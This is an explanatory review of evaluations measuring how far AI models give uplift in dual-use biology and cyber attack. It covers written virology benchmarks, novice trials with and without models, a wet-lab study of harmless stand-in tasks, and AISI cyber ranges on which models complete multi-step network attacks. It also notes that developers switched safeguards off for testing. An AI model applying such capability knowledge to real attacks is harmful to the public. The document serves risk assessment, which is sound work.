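It would be a mistake to conclude that o3 knows twice as much as the experts. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, describe the answer format: each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out all the true ones and none of the false ones. Suppose that a question has five statements and that someone has the same chance, s, of judging each one correctly. If the judgements are independent,

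chance of a fully correct answer = s⁵.

A score of 22% then corresponds to judging about 74% of statements correctly, and 44% corresponds to about 85%. The model still does better, but by much less than a factor of two.

The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. In a laboratory, colleagues are often the best source of tacit knowledge, so the experts' average score probably understates what they could solve at work.

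Written answers can measure some of what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, because the virologists put it into words when they wrote the questions, but they can't measure bodily skill. The questions also leave out part of the troubleshooting. The reader learns that something has gone wrong, gets the relevant details and can choose from a list that includes the right explanation, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to notice the failure and describe it before a model can diagnose it.

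The pictures bring the test a little closer to the laboratory, where people judge much of their work by eye. But some evaluators use only the questions without pictures. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025, and found that the top score on these questions rose more than fourfold over that period. The rise is strong evidence that models got better at written diagnosis, but not that they could interpret a novice's photograph.

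A low score is therefore easier to interpret than a high one. If a model can't pick the right diagnosis from a list, with the failure already described, it is unlikely to be much help to a confused novice. A high-scoring model may still not help, depending on what the novice notices and asks.

ProtocolQA, another written test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols, is part of LAB-Bench, a collection of multiple-choice tests of practical biology research. Each LAB-Bench question has only one right option, so a guess is more likely to be right than on the Virology Capabilities Test. Someone guessing among four options will be right 25% of the time, but someone guessing whether each of five statements is true or false will get all five right only about 3% of the time. The same score on the two tests therefore doesn't mean the same skill.

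Tests can also ask models to write instructions instead of choosing answers, but experts need a long time to grade what the models write. In a RAND study, *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) used an automated grader to score 11 models, partly on step-by-step instructions for common laboratory techniques. In preliminary checks, the grader did about as well as human experts using the same marking schemes. Persaud and colleagues want a more rigorous study of its accuracy, and they found it difficult to write marking schemes that dealt properly with clarity and the order of steps, both of which novices depend on heavily.

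Automated grading would let evaluators test many more models and techniques before release. But a grader that always agreed with the experts would also repeat their mistakes. To find those mistakes, someone would have to follow the instructions in a laboratory and compare the results with the grades.

### Novices answering with a model's help

A model's own score doesn't show how well a novice would do with it. Zhang and colleagues gave novices tasks from eight sets of biology problems, including the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices could use several models, among them o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, while the control group had only the internet. The novices did all the work in writing or on a computer.

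Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. They also report that accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, which is only about three and a half times as high. The figures differ because 4.16 is an odds ratio. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so for the control group they are

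0.05 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.053.

Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of about 0.219 for the novices with models. To turn odds back into accuracy, divide them by one plus the odds:

0.219 ÷ 1.219 ≈ 18%.

The 95% interval for the odds ratio corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 12% to 27%.

An odds ratio is close to a ratio of accuracies when correct answers are rare, but the two differ more as accuracy rises. If the control group had answered half the questions correctly, the same odds ratio would have meant an accuracy of 81% for the group with models, which is 1.6 times as high. The wording "4.16 times more accurate" could therefore mislead people even if the calculation is correct. The novices with models still got more than four in five answers wrong.

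On the Virology Capabilities Test, the control group scored 5.1% and the novices with models scored 27.7%, above the experts' 22.2%. However, the novices had up to an hour and a half for each question, at least three times as long as the experts. The control group was also at an unusual disadvantage because the test was designed to use questions that web searches don't easily answer. The group's score was about what random guessing would produce on questions with four or five statements. A real project also involves many routine questions that a search engine can answer, and the model's advantage on those would probably be smaller. But the questions that a search can't answer may be the ones that stop a novice.

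Ten people did all the short written tasks, alternating between working with and without models. This reduces the risk that one condition had better participants. But ten people are too few to represent novices in general, however many questions each answered.

Models often did better alone than with a novice. On a test of molecular biology techniques, models working alone scored 0.492, experts 0.325 and novices with models 0.253. The models' scores alone would therefore have overestimated what these novices could do with them. The novices evidently failed to use much of the help available, so training in how to use a model might increase uplift even if the model stayed the same.

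Zhang and colleagues estimate that novices' answers written with models were 37 percentage points more likely to include the correction of a major error (95% interval about 6 to 67 points). This is some evidence that models help with the troubleshooting that planning-stage exercises leave out, but the estimate is imprecise, and language models, not human readers, classified the answers.

### Why did one long task show no gain?

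The exception was a long virology design task in several parts. Novices with models scored 0.534 and the control group 0.582, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models could add little because every participant received the key scientific paper and time to study it, and so had to interpret the paper but not find it.

If that explanation is right, some of the uplift on the other tasks may have come from finding information rather than applying it. A determined attacker might find the same paper without a model, given enough time. But only about 15 people attempted the long task, and two groups of seven or eight could easily produce a null result even if the models made a large difference.

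The marking may also have hidden a difference. The Virology Capabilities Test gives no credit for an answer that is almost right, while the long task gave partial credit for each criterion met. If a fatal omission loses no more marks than a trivial one, a model could make people's designs much better by helping them avoid fatal errors without raising their marks much.

Length may also have affected the marks, a problem OpenAI warned about in its own written test. Across the whole study, answers written with models were about 38 words longer and slightly less clear. The extra words might have earned marks for completeness or caused a grader to miss a correct point. The long task can't show which happened. Still, its results and those of Anthropic's protocol trials, in which models did raise scores, are together a reason to report fatal errors separately from the total.

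A marking scheme can easily go wrong, as it did in the same task. The participants' instructions accidentally left out a section that accounted for 3 of the 10 criteria in the final part. Zhang and colleagues marked the participants on the other seven, but the models working alone on all ten. Both groups of novices had the same instructions, so the error does little to explain why their scores were similar, but it makes the comparison between novices and models unreliable.

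### What can harmless laboratory work stand in for?

Zhang and colleagues call it an urgent open question whether their results would carry over to a physical laboratory. A stand-in task can address this because participants have to handle equipment, follow instructions by hand and deal with real failures. It might test whether they can measure small volumes accurately or avoid contamination.

To apply the result to misuse, evaluators have to assume that a model helps about as much with a skill in harmful work as in harmless work. In practice, it could help more or less. A common harmless procedure may have many manuals and videos, so the control group can do well without a model. A harmful one may be harder to look up, so a model that could explain it might help more. But the model might also have less information about the harmful procedure, or refuse to discuss it.

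A stand-in task gives better evidence about absolute risk when it is clearly easier than the harmful work. If novices fail at the easier task even with a model's help, they would very probably fail at the harder one, but success would show only that they can do the easier task. This reasoning doesn't work for uplift, since a model might make little difference to a simple task and a large difference to a difficult one.

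A trial also needs more participants when the task is harder. Suppose a model triples the success rate. If the rate rises from 20% to 60%, a trial with just over 20 people per group has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it rises from 1% to 3%, the trial needs more than 750 people per group for the same chance. Evaluators therefore have a practical reason to choose a task that a fair number of novices can complete, even though the harmful work may be much harder.

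Organisers also have good reasons to divide a long project into separate tasks. Supervisors can keep each task safe, and someone who fails the first can still attempt the second. But they have to give everyone sound materials at the start of every task, whereas in a continuous project people would have to use whatever they had made themselves.

Suppose 30 of 100 participants make a mistake in the first task that stays hidden until the third. In a divided trial, the organisers replace the faulty material before the third task, so the mistake does no further damage. The trial therefore doesn't measure whether a model could trace the later failure back to its cause. Dividing the work also removes decisions about what to do next, when to start again and whether a result is good enough to build on.

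SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes an experiment in which a laboratory robot did the physical work in place of a novice. It was meant to check whether scores on a computer-based task carried over to a real laboratory. A human assistant gave the model the kit instructions, told it where the materials were and supplied live photographs. An experiment like this can expose instructions that look right on a screen but fail with real equipment. It can't show how a novice would manage, because a robot handles liquids consistently and the assistant did some of the observing.

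### Running a whole attack on a closed network

In cyber security, evaluators can build a copy of a company's network, let a model attack it and delete the copy afterwards, so they don't have to divide the project or use a harmless substitute for each skill. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, calls these simulated networks cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", involves a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours.

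In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attack on this range. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version of Mythos Preview may well have been better, but each version had only ten attempts, so chance could easily explain the difference between three successes and six.

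The April results also show why scores on separate tasks are hard to combine. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level challenges, which test particular skills in isolation. If every step of the range had been equally hard and the model had been allowed only one try at each, the chance of completing all 32 would have been

0.73³² ≈ 0.004%.

The model completed the range 30% of the time, which would require a success rate of about 96% per step under the same assumptions. Most of the steps were probably easier than the expert challenges, and the model could also recover from mistakes. An analyst with only the separate scores would not have known how much to adjust for either factor. Combining the results of separate laboratory tasks raises the same problem, but in biology nobody can run the whole attack to check the estimate.

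A range can also show where an attempt failed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how evaluators group the 32 steps into nine milestones and score a model's progress through them. In April, Mythos Preview could not complete a second range, which simulated an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office network, so its failure showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The newer version completed that range in 3 of 10 attempts.

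These early ranges lacked much of what protects a real company, including active defenders and defensive tools. Models faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm, and they started with access to the network, so they didn't have to break in. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), AISI cautions that its evidence doesn't show how models would perform against defended company systems.

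By the end of the year, AISI had tested models on a harder network, described in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), with stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 that an unrelated fault did not interrupt. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's results are strong evidence of a high success rate on this network, since a model with a true rate below about 78% would complete all 12 runs less than 5% of the time.

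Even this network was easier to attack than a well-defended one. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's reservations: the range had automated protection on its computers but no security team to respond to an attack, it was small, and the models had a single narrow goal. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't show what the public could do with the released products.

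Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. The lack of defenders in the test therefore casts doubt on whether AI could break into well-protected companies, but much less doubt on whether it could break into companies with no security team.

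A separate test suggests that the missing defenders matter. In September 2026, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on individual tasks in network attack, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85%. On evasion, the two models scored 52% and 51%. A range without defenders would capture the first two improvements but hardly test evasion, which had barely changed. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

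A test that runs the whole attack is harmless only while the network stays closed. In August 2026, AISI published an incident report about one of its own range exercises.

The ranges also leave out the human attacker. The models worked alone, with no control group, so the results are evidence of what a model can do, not of uplift, meaning how much it could help a person. Help Net Security notes that AISI did not measure this. AISI could measure it by giving people the same closed network and letting only half of them use a model. That trial would cover every step from first access to the final goal, which no lawful trial of a biological attack could do.

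## What happened when novices tried the laboratory work?

The first laboratory trials were too small to show whether a model helps novices. Romero-Severson and colleagues had ten participants, and Anthropic ran a small study in 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that hands-on studies had been rare, and that they had ten participants or fewer, were short, or both. Suppose a pilot splits ten people evenly, and four of the five with a model succeed but only one of the five without, an apparent fourfold uplift. Even if the model made no difference, chance would put the model group at least that far ahead about one time in ten.

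Active Site, a research non-profit in Massachusetts, ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. The trial had 153 participants and 39 four-hour sessions. It cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to a post by one of its authors for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

### How the trial worked

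Most of the participants were undergraduates, and about half were in a biological field. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. After everyone took a four-hour course on using language models, an independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to work with language models and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone. Both groups averaged 5 or less on a 30-point survey of laboratory experience.

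The model group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including o3, Gemini 2.5, Claude Opus 4 and, for about the last two weeks, GPT-5. The developers' safety classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous content, were off, so refusals should have been less of a problem than in RAND's exercise. The organisers blocked the control group from using language models, including the AI summaries in search results. Both groups could read online forums, but they could not post questions or use email or messaging.

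There were five harmless stand-in tasks. The first was a warm-up in handling small volumes of liquid. Three more formed the core sequence: keeping cells alive and growing (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (cloning), and producing a harmless virus. Together, these three stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. In the fifth, participants measured how much genetic material a sample contained.

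For each task, participants received a goal but no instructions. They had to find a procedure, choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try as often as they liked. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and kept the tasks separate, so the trial tested only part of what it takes to carry out a plan.

Two couriers collected the finished samples and mixed those from both groups, so the staff who assessed them did not know who had used a model. The staff checked the samples against fixed criteria, mostly with instruments, such as a machine that counts living cells. Fluent writing can't affect these measurements the way it can affect the grading of a written plan.

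Hong and colleagues changed some of the criteria for success. After the study, they lowered the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level, because they had given participants too little starting material to reach it. They did this before they knew who was in which group, so they could not have used the change to favour either group. Still, the absolute success rates depend partly on where the organisers set the pass marks.

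### What the trial found

Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome, success at all three core tasks, before the trial began. Four people in the model group (5.2%) achieved this, compared with five in the control group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates, called the risk ratio, was 0.79.

| Task | With models | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | 0.759 |
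| Handling liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | 0.059 |
| Cloning (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | 0.752 |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | 0.192 |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | 0.290 |

The p-values are one-sided, because Hong and colleagues had asked only whether models help.

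In cell culture, the model group was ahead by nearly 14 percentage points, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). Hong and colleagues had first registered a simpler test, but they replaced it before they knew who was in which group, because it is unreliable when very few people succeed. In its basic form, the simpler test would give a p-value of about 0.04 for cell culture, below the usual threshold of 0.05. Both tests use the same data, so it would be unwise to draw very different conclusions from the two p-values.

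Among the 128 people who met the attendance requirement, 79.7% of those with models succeeded in cell culture, compared with 62.5% of those without, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). Leaving out the other 25 people removes two successes from each group, along with 11 failures from the model group and 10 from the control group, which widens the gap from about 14 percentage points to 17. The result for people who attended is a fair estimate of how models affect the success of those who persist, as long as the people who dropped out of the two groups were alike. The result for all participants doesn't need that assumption because it keeps everyone in their assigned group.

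The model group also worked faster on some tasks. Half of its members had succeeded at cell culture by day 31, and the control group reached that point on day 45. Among those who succeeded, the typical participant needed three attempts with a model and four without one. In the warm-up, it was five attempts with a model and eight without. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in speed for the harder tasks, which most people in both groups never finished.

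Finally, the researchers divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The model group was ahead at every step except the last step of cloning, where people had to produce two flawless assemblies.

### How can all of these results be true?

The main result depends on the nine people who finished the core sequence. One more finisher in the model group would have made the two groups level. With so few finishers, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. If models really made completion 1.4 times as likely, raising it from 6.6% to about 9%, the model group would still have fewer finishers than the control group in roughly one trial out of five.

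Help with one core task also doesn't affect the main result unless the same person completes the other two. Eleven more people succeeded at cell culture in the model group than in the control group, but most of the people who could grow cells got no further. Fourteen people in the model group produced the virus, but only four of them completed all three core tasks. In the control group, nine people produced the virus and five of them completed all three. Cloning held the model group back, and it was the only task in which models brought no visible gain in final success.

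The model group's lead at 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence that the model helped than it looks, because the steps are far from independent. If each step were an independent coin toss, chance would put the model group ahead at 21 or more only about once in 180,000 trials. But nobody reaches the fifth step of a task without passing the first four, so a group in which a few more people start a task will tend to stay ahead at every step that follows.

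A better analysis uses how far each person got. With it, Hong and colleagues put the probability that models helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. This is fairly good evidence of some benefit, but much less certain than the count of steps suggests. The count also depends on which steps are included. Active Site's summary of the trial for general readers gives it as 16 of 17. Hong and colleagues had also preregistered a slightly different milestone for virus production, on which the control group was narrowly ahead, by 13.2% to 13.0%.

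The researchers pooled the five tasks in a single statistical analysis that allowed for differences in ability between participants. They estimated that models make success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and a probability of about 85% that the true effect is positive. For the core sequence, the same analysis gives a ratio of 1.32, although the raw ratio was 0.79. The two differ because very few people completed the whole sequence, so the pooled analysis also uses results from tasks at which many people succeeded, above all cell culture.

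Pooling results across tasks is reasonable if models help to a similar degree with each. They may not, since the raw results for cell culture and cloning point in opposite directions. Hong and colleagues also chose this analysis after seeing the results, though other versions of it gave similar pooled estimates. Cubing 1.42 to get a nearly threefold uplift for the core sequence would also be a mistake, because the same able people tend to succeed at every stage.

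So the results are consistent. An uplift of about 1.4 lies inside the interval for every row except the warm-up, where 78% of the control group succeeded, so the uplift could have been only 1.29 even if everyone in the model group had succeeded. An uplift of 1, meaning no effect, lies inside every interval. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect on novices in mid-2025, but weak evidence on whether the effect was small or zero.

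### Why could the trial miss a doubling?

The organisers had planned for many more successes. Before the trial, they simulated the core tasks using figures from pilot work and chose a sample large enough to give 90% statistical power if those figures were right.

| Task | Planned, internet only | Planned, with models | Observed, internet only | Observed, with models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
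| Cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

They were nearly right about how many people would manage cell culture with the internet alone, but badly wrong about the other two tasks. They also expected models to help most with cloning and least with cell culture, but the reverse happened.

Because so few participants succeeded, the trial lost most of its statistical power. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the control group's actual success rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 for the core sequence and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3. An odds ratio of 2 would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. So even if a model nearly doubled the share of novices who completed the sequence, the trial would have had almost a two-in-three chance of a null result.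 A trial would need well over 400 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting that difference.

Outside forecasters had also expected more success. In a companion survey, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) forecast that 12% of the control group and 27% of the model group would complete the core sequence. METR reports that the result surprised most of them and led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat.

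The trial gave good grounds for lowering estimates of how many novices could do this work in eight weeks, with or without a model, but much less reason to revise estimates of how many times better novices do with a model. The forecasters expected the model group to do 2.25 times as well as the control group, and the trial does not exclude this, since the interval for the ratio extends to 2.62. They also expected a gap of 15 percentage points. The trial does exclude a difference of that size under these conditions, since the interval for the observed gap runs from −9.9 to +6.9 points.

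### What stopped people?

More than half of the control group succeeded at cell culture without a language model or advice from anyone. The work requires sterile technique and the ability to judge whether cells are healthy, both textbook examples of tacit knowledge, which people are thought to learn from a mentor. Hong and colleagues describe the success rate as much higher than anticipated. But their own planning figure was 53%, so the result contradicts a common assumption in the field more than it contradicts their forecast.

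Video may have partly substituted for a mentor. In the exit surveys, participants in both groups named YouTube as helpful more often than they named any single language model. This comparison slightly disadvantages the models, because participants in the model group could split their answers among several of them. But the result is what one would expect for physical skills, because a video of someone's hands can show an angle or a speed that a written answer can only suggest. Video also helps people with and without a model equally.

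Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while those without models became more convinced that they were missing out. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the model users were probably disappointed with the models and not just with the difficulty of the work.

Participants may not have used the models well. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image, even though a photograph is often the easiest way to ask what has gone wrong in an experiment. METR's author thinks many people may be slow to learn how to get the most from a model, in which case the trial would understate what a more practised user could do. Hong and colleagues found no statistically significant link between heavier use and success at cell culture, but the odds ratio of 1.39 had an interval from 0.71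 to 2.73, too wide to show that use doesn't matter. People also ask for more help when they are failing, which would hide a benefit.

A test of abstract reasoning predicted success at cell culture better than any other factor examined. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly double the odds of success, while earlier laboratory experience made almost no difference. Everyone in the trial was close to a beginner, however, so more substantial experience could still matter. The results also suggest that novices differ widely in their chances of success.

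Cloning was different because much of it happens at a computer. Before touching any equipment, participants had to examine DNA sequences, decide which pieces would fit together, and request the right materials. The model group sent its first requests sooner than the control group but asked for the correct materials at about the same rate. Hong and colleagues found that the models frequently generated wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

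### How much of the failure was manual?

When the results appeared, some people took them as proof that tacit knowledge protects against misuse, and others thought that the models of mid-2025 were not good enough. The next generation of models might remove the obstacle if it was bad advice, but a better chatbot will not soon make up for a lack of hands-on skill.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, which favours bad advice as the explanation for the lack of uplift in at least one part of the work. They used chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find out what the model group had done in the cloning task. They concentrated on how the group chose DNA pieces and a method for joining them, a step that requires no manual skill.

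In the trial's original count, 60 people in the model group requested materials, 56 of them requested the correct ones, and 12 succeeded. On those figures, about four in five of the people who had the materials they needed failed in the laboratory, which would be strong evidence that practical skill was the limiting factor.

But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces of DNA, only some of which were correct. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks for what each person had used in their last attempt, and found that 27 of the 60 had used the wrong pieces and another four had used the right pieces with the wrong method. That left 29 people who had a chance of success when they began the physical work. Twelve of them succeeded, so the success rate at the bench was 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56).

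The original count had the same weakness as a lenient grader of written plans. A request that includes the right items among several wrong ones looks correct even if the participant doesn't know which ones to use. The mistake became visible only when the participant had to choose an item and use it.

If everyone had chosen correctly and 41% of all 60 had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12, and the model group's success rate for cloning would have risen from 16% to about 32%. These estimates are probably too high, because people who recognized a model's bad advice, or asked a question good enough to get a correct answer, were probably more capable than the rest and might have done better at the bench too. Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as the most the bench success rate could have been, and say that nobody can know whether the others would have failed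 later for some other reason.

Without the same figures for the control group, the recount also can't show that bad advice cancelled out an advantage the models would otherwise have given. People working from the internet alone must have chosen wrong pieces too, yet 14 of them completed the task. If they chose wrongly about as often as the people using models, the models were no better than the internet at this step, but if they did so much less often, the models made people's choices worse.

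Active Site had chosen the models partly for their high scores on written cloning problems, so it is odd that they did not help novices enough with a written step. Poorly worded questions from the novices are probably part of the reason, since Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models handled poor prompts much worse than 2026 models do.

The recount shifts part of the blame for failures at one task from manual skill to the advice participants received, but manual skill still matters. In the recount, 17 of the 29 people who had the right pieces and the right method failed. In virus production, where the organisers gave participants the DNA they needed, fewer than one in five people in either group succeeded.

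Other SecureBio scientists, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, drew a broader conclusion in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026). Based on about 60 years of laboratory work between them, they argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills, and that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on people's inexperience. The trial supports them on cell culture, which beginners learned in a few weeks from videos, but much less on the whole sequence, which about 94% of participants failed to complete even though someone else had stocked the laboratory.

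### Have newer models changed the result?

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial in which novices used 2026 models. Four new frontier models came out during Active Site's trial, and developers have released many stronger ones since.

The closest thing to an update comes from Rodriguez and colleagues, who found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. They conclude that future trials could find greater uplift. That seems likely for cloning, where the models gave wrong advice and a corrected answer leads directly to a better choice. It is less clear for virus production, because nobody has shown that models' mistakes caused the failures there. Novices might also fail to ask for the better answers or to act on them.

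Active Site says it intends to repeat the trial as models improve, and METR's author would like to see such trials every six months. The organisers could plan a repeat using the control group's success rate, whereas they had no realistic estimate the first time. If 6.6% of people still complete the core sequence with the internet alone, a repeat of the same size would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 15 percentage points, which METR's author gives as an example of a larger uplift. The chance of detecting a doubling would still be well under half.

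## What do the laboratory trials leave out?

Active Site's trial tested much more of the execution than grading a plan does, but Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that its participants could set up a working laboratory or complete a whole project by themselves. The organisers left out some parts of a real project and restricted how people could work on the rest. Some of these choices made success easier than it would be for an attacker, and others made it harder. Their effect on uplift is less clear because most applied to people both with and without a model.

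### Materials and links between tasks

Participants worked in an equipped laboratory and requested what they needed from an inventory. They didn't have to find premises, pay for anything or persuade a supplier to sell to them. An attacker has to do all of this, so in this respect the trial's success rates overestimate absolute risk. The bias is almost certainly in this direction, because an extra stage can only lower the overall chance of success.

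The trial understated uplift if models help people get materials, but its ratio is unaffected if they make no difference at that stage. Models could also hinder people by giving bad advice about materials. In the trial, someone who followed such advice could make another request, whereas a buyer would lose money and perhaps weeks. The organisers also had participants' DNA checked each day and returned the results within 24 hours. An attacker might wait much longer to find out about a mistake.

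Researchers have tested parts of this stage, but with AI systems working alone. RAND's *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (2026) describes how eight AI agents designed DNA segments, operated a benchtop machine that makes DNA and wrote laboratory instructions. Performance varied, but every model produced biologically coherent designs in at least some attempts. Models can therefore do some of the technical work of getting materials. The test didn't measure uplift, because it had no control group of people. It also didn't show whether a supplier would accept an order.

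Hong and colleagues also kept the tasks mostly separate and made some of them, especially cloning, simpler than the real work. Active Site says the harmless virus they used is generally considered simpler to build than a common disease-causing one. These choices probably raised the success rates.

The trial did link two of the core tasks, because people had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. In the model group, 53 people succeeded at cell culture and 14 of them (26%) went on to produce the virus. In the control group, 42 succeeded and 9 of them (21%) went on to produce it. The model group's overall ratio for virus production therefore has two parts:

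1.25 (cell culture) × 1.23 (virus production among those who qualified) ≈ 1.54.

About half of the model group's apparent lead in virus production came from the earlier task. The second ratio is only a rough guide, because the people who qualified were no longer two randomly chosen groups. Still, the calculation shows how help with one task can carry forward when tasks are linked, and undetected mistakes carry forward too. A fully linked project would almost certainly have had fewer successes, but the uplift could have been larger or smaller.

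### Time and users

The trial's rules made success harder. Participants had 156 hours in the laboratory, about four weeks of full-time work. They weren't allowed to study the subject between sessions or ask another person for technical help. A determined novice could work for a year and read every evening, so the trial probably understates what such a person could eventually do.

A longer trial could have either reduced or increased the uplift. On average, the model group succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier than the control group, which might have caught up with more time. On the harder tasks, which few people finished, the model group might have turned its early progress into more successes.

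The participants were probably more capable and persistent than typical novices. The organisers recruited them around Boston, partly through universities, and four in five were undergraduates. They received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the study, and on average they attended 37 of the 39 sessions. People chosen at random from the public would probably have had less success. Real attackers might be more motivated than paid volunteers, but nobody knows how many would persist through months of failed experiments.

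Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, makes a broader point about users in his February 2026 post for METR. A trial measures a model and its user together, so a disappointing result may mean that the model lacks the ability or that people haven't learned to draw on it. Suppose a model answers 90% of well-put questions correctly but only 40% of vague ones. Novices who put one question in five well will get correct advice half the time:

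(0.2 × 90%) + (0.8 × 40%) = 50%.

Practised users who phrase four out of five questions well will get correct advice from the same model 80% of the time. A newer model that answered vague questions correctly 80% of the time would help the novices just as much, without training them. This may already be happening, since Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models handle poor prompts much better.

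The participants had little preparation. Their four-hour course covered writing prompts, using images and dealing with false answers, but included no examples from the study's tasks. Usage ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image. Righetti adds that other developers may need months to build tools that make a new model more useful.

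However, the trial doesn't show that better use would have changed the result. In cell culture, people who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed. The odds ratio was 0.95, with an interval from 0.59 to 1.52, so a moderate benefit remains possible. Practice may not be enough, either. In Zhang and colleagues' written tests, ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy worked on the short tasks over two months, yet the models often did better on their own.

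The trial probably understates the uplift for practised users, though nobody has measured by how much. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst case. Organisers could measure the effect of practice by adding a third group with the same models and several weeks of training.

### Why are there no trials with experts?

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of how much a model helps trained biologists. The experts in Anthropic's trials wrote protocols and plans but didn't carry them out. Active Site has mentioned doctoral students as a group it could study next.

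The forum post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that uplift for experts matters more than uplift for novices when assessing existential risk, and that it will come first. The claim about timing is plausible, since people who can already do most of the work need help with fewer steps. Whether expert uplift matters more depends on how much each group's chance of success rises and how many people in each group try. If an expert had a 10% chance of success and a novice 0.1%, a model that multiplied the expert's chance by 1.5 would add 5 percentage points, while one that multiplied the novice's chance by 5 would add only 0.4. But if more than about 12 times as many novices as experts tried, the novices would account for more of the extra successes.

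Experts may also get more from the same model. In *LabBench* (unrelated to LAB-Bench), Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 points in real research projects and asked them to choose the next experiment. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next step, even though one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. An expert might give such a hint, but a novice usually couldn't. The test is a limited guide because each agent tried each task only once and the criteria were based on what the laboratory had chosen, and another experiment might have been as good.

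Trials with experts are harder to design than trials with novices. Righetti points out that teams of experts are harder to recruit, that success in new research is harder to define than success with an established protocol, and that research with possible harmful uses needs closer oversight. Experts also differ more from one another, since one may have three years of relevant experience and another 20.

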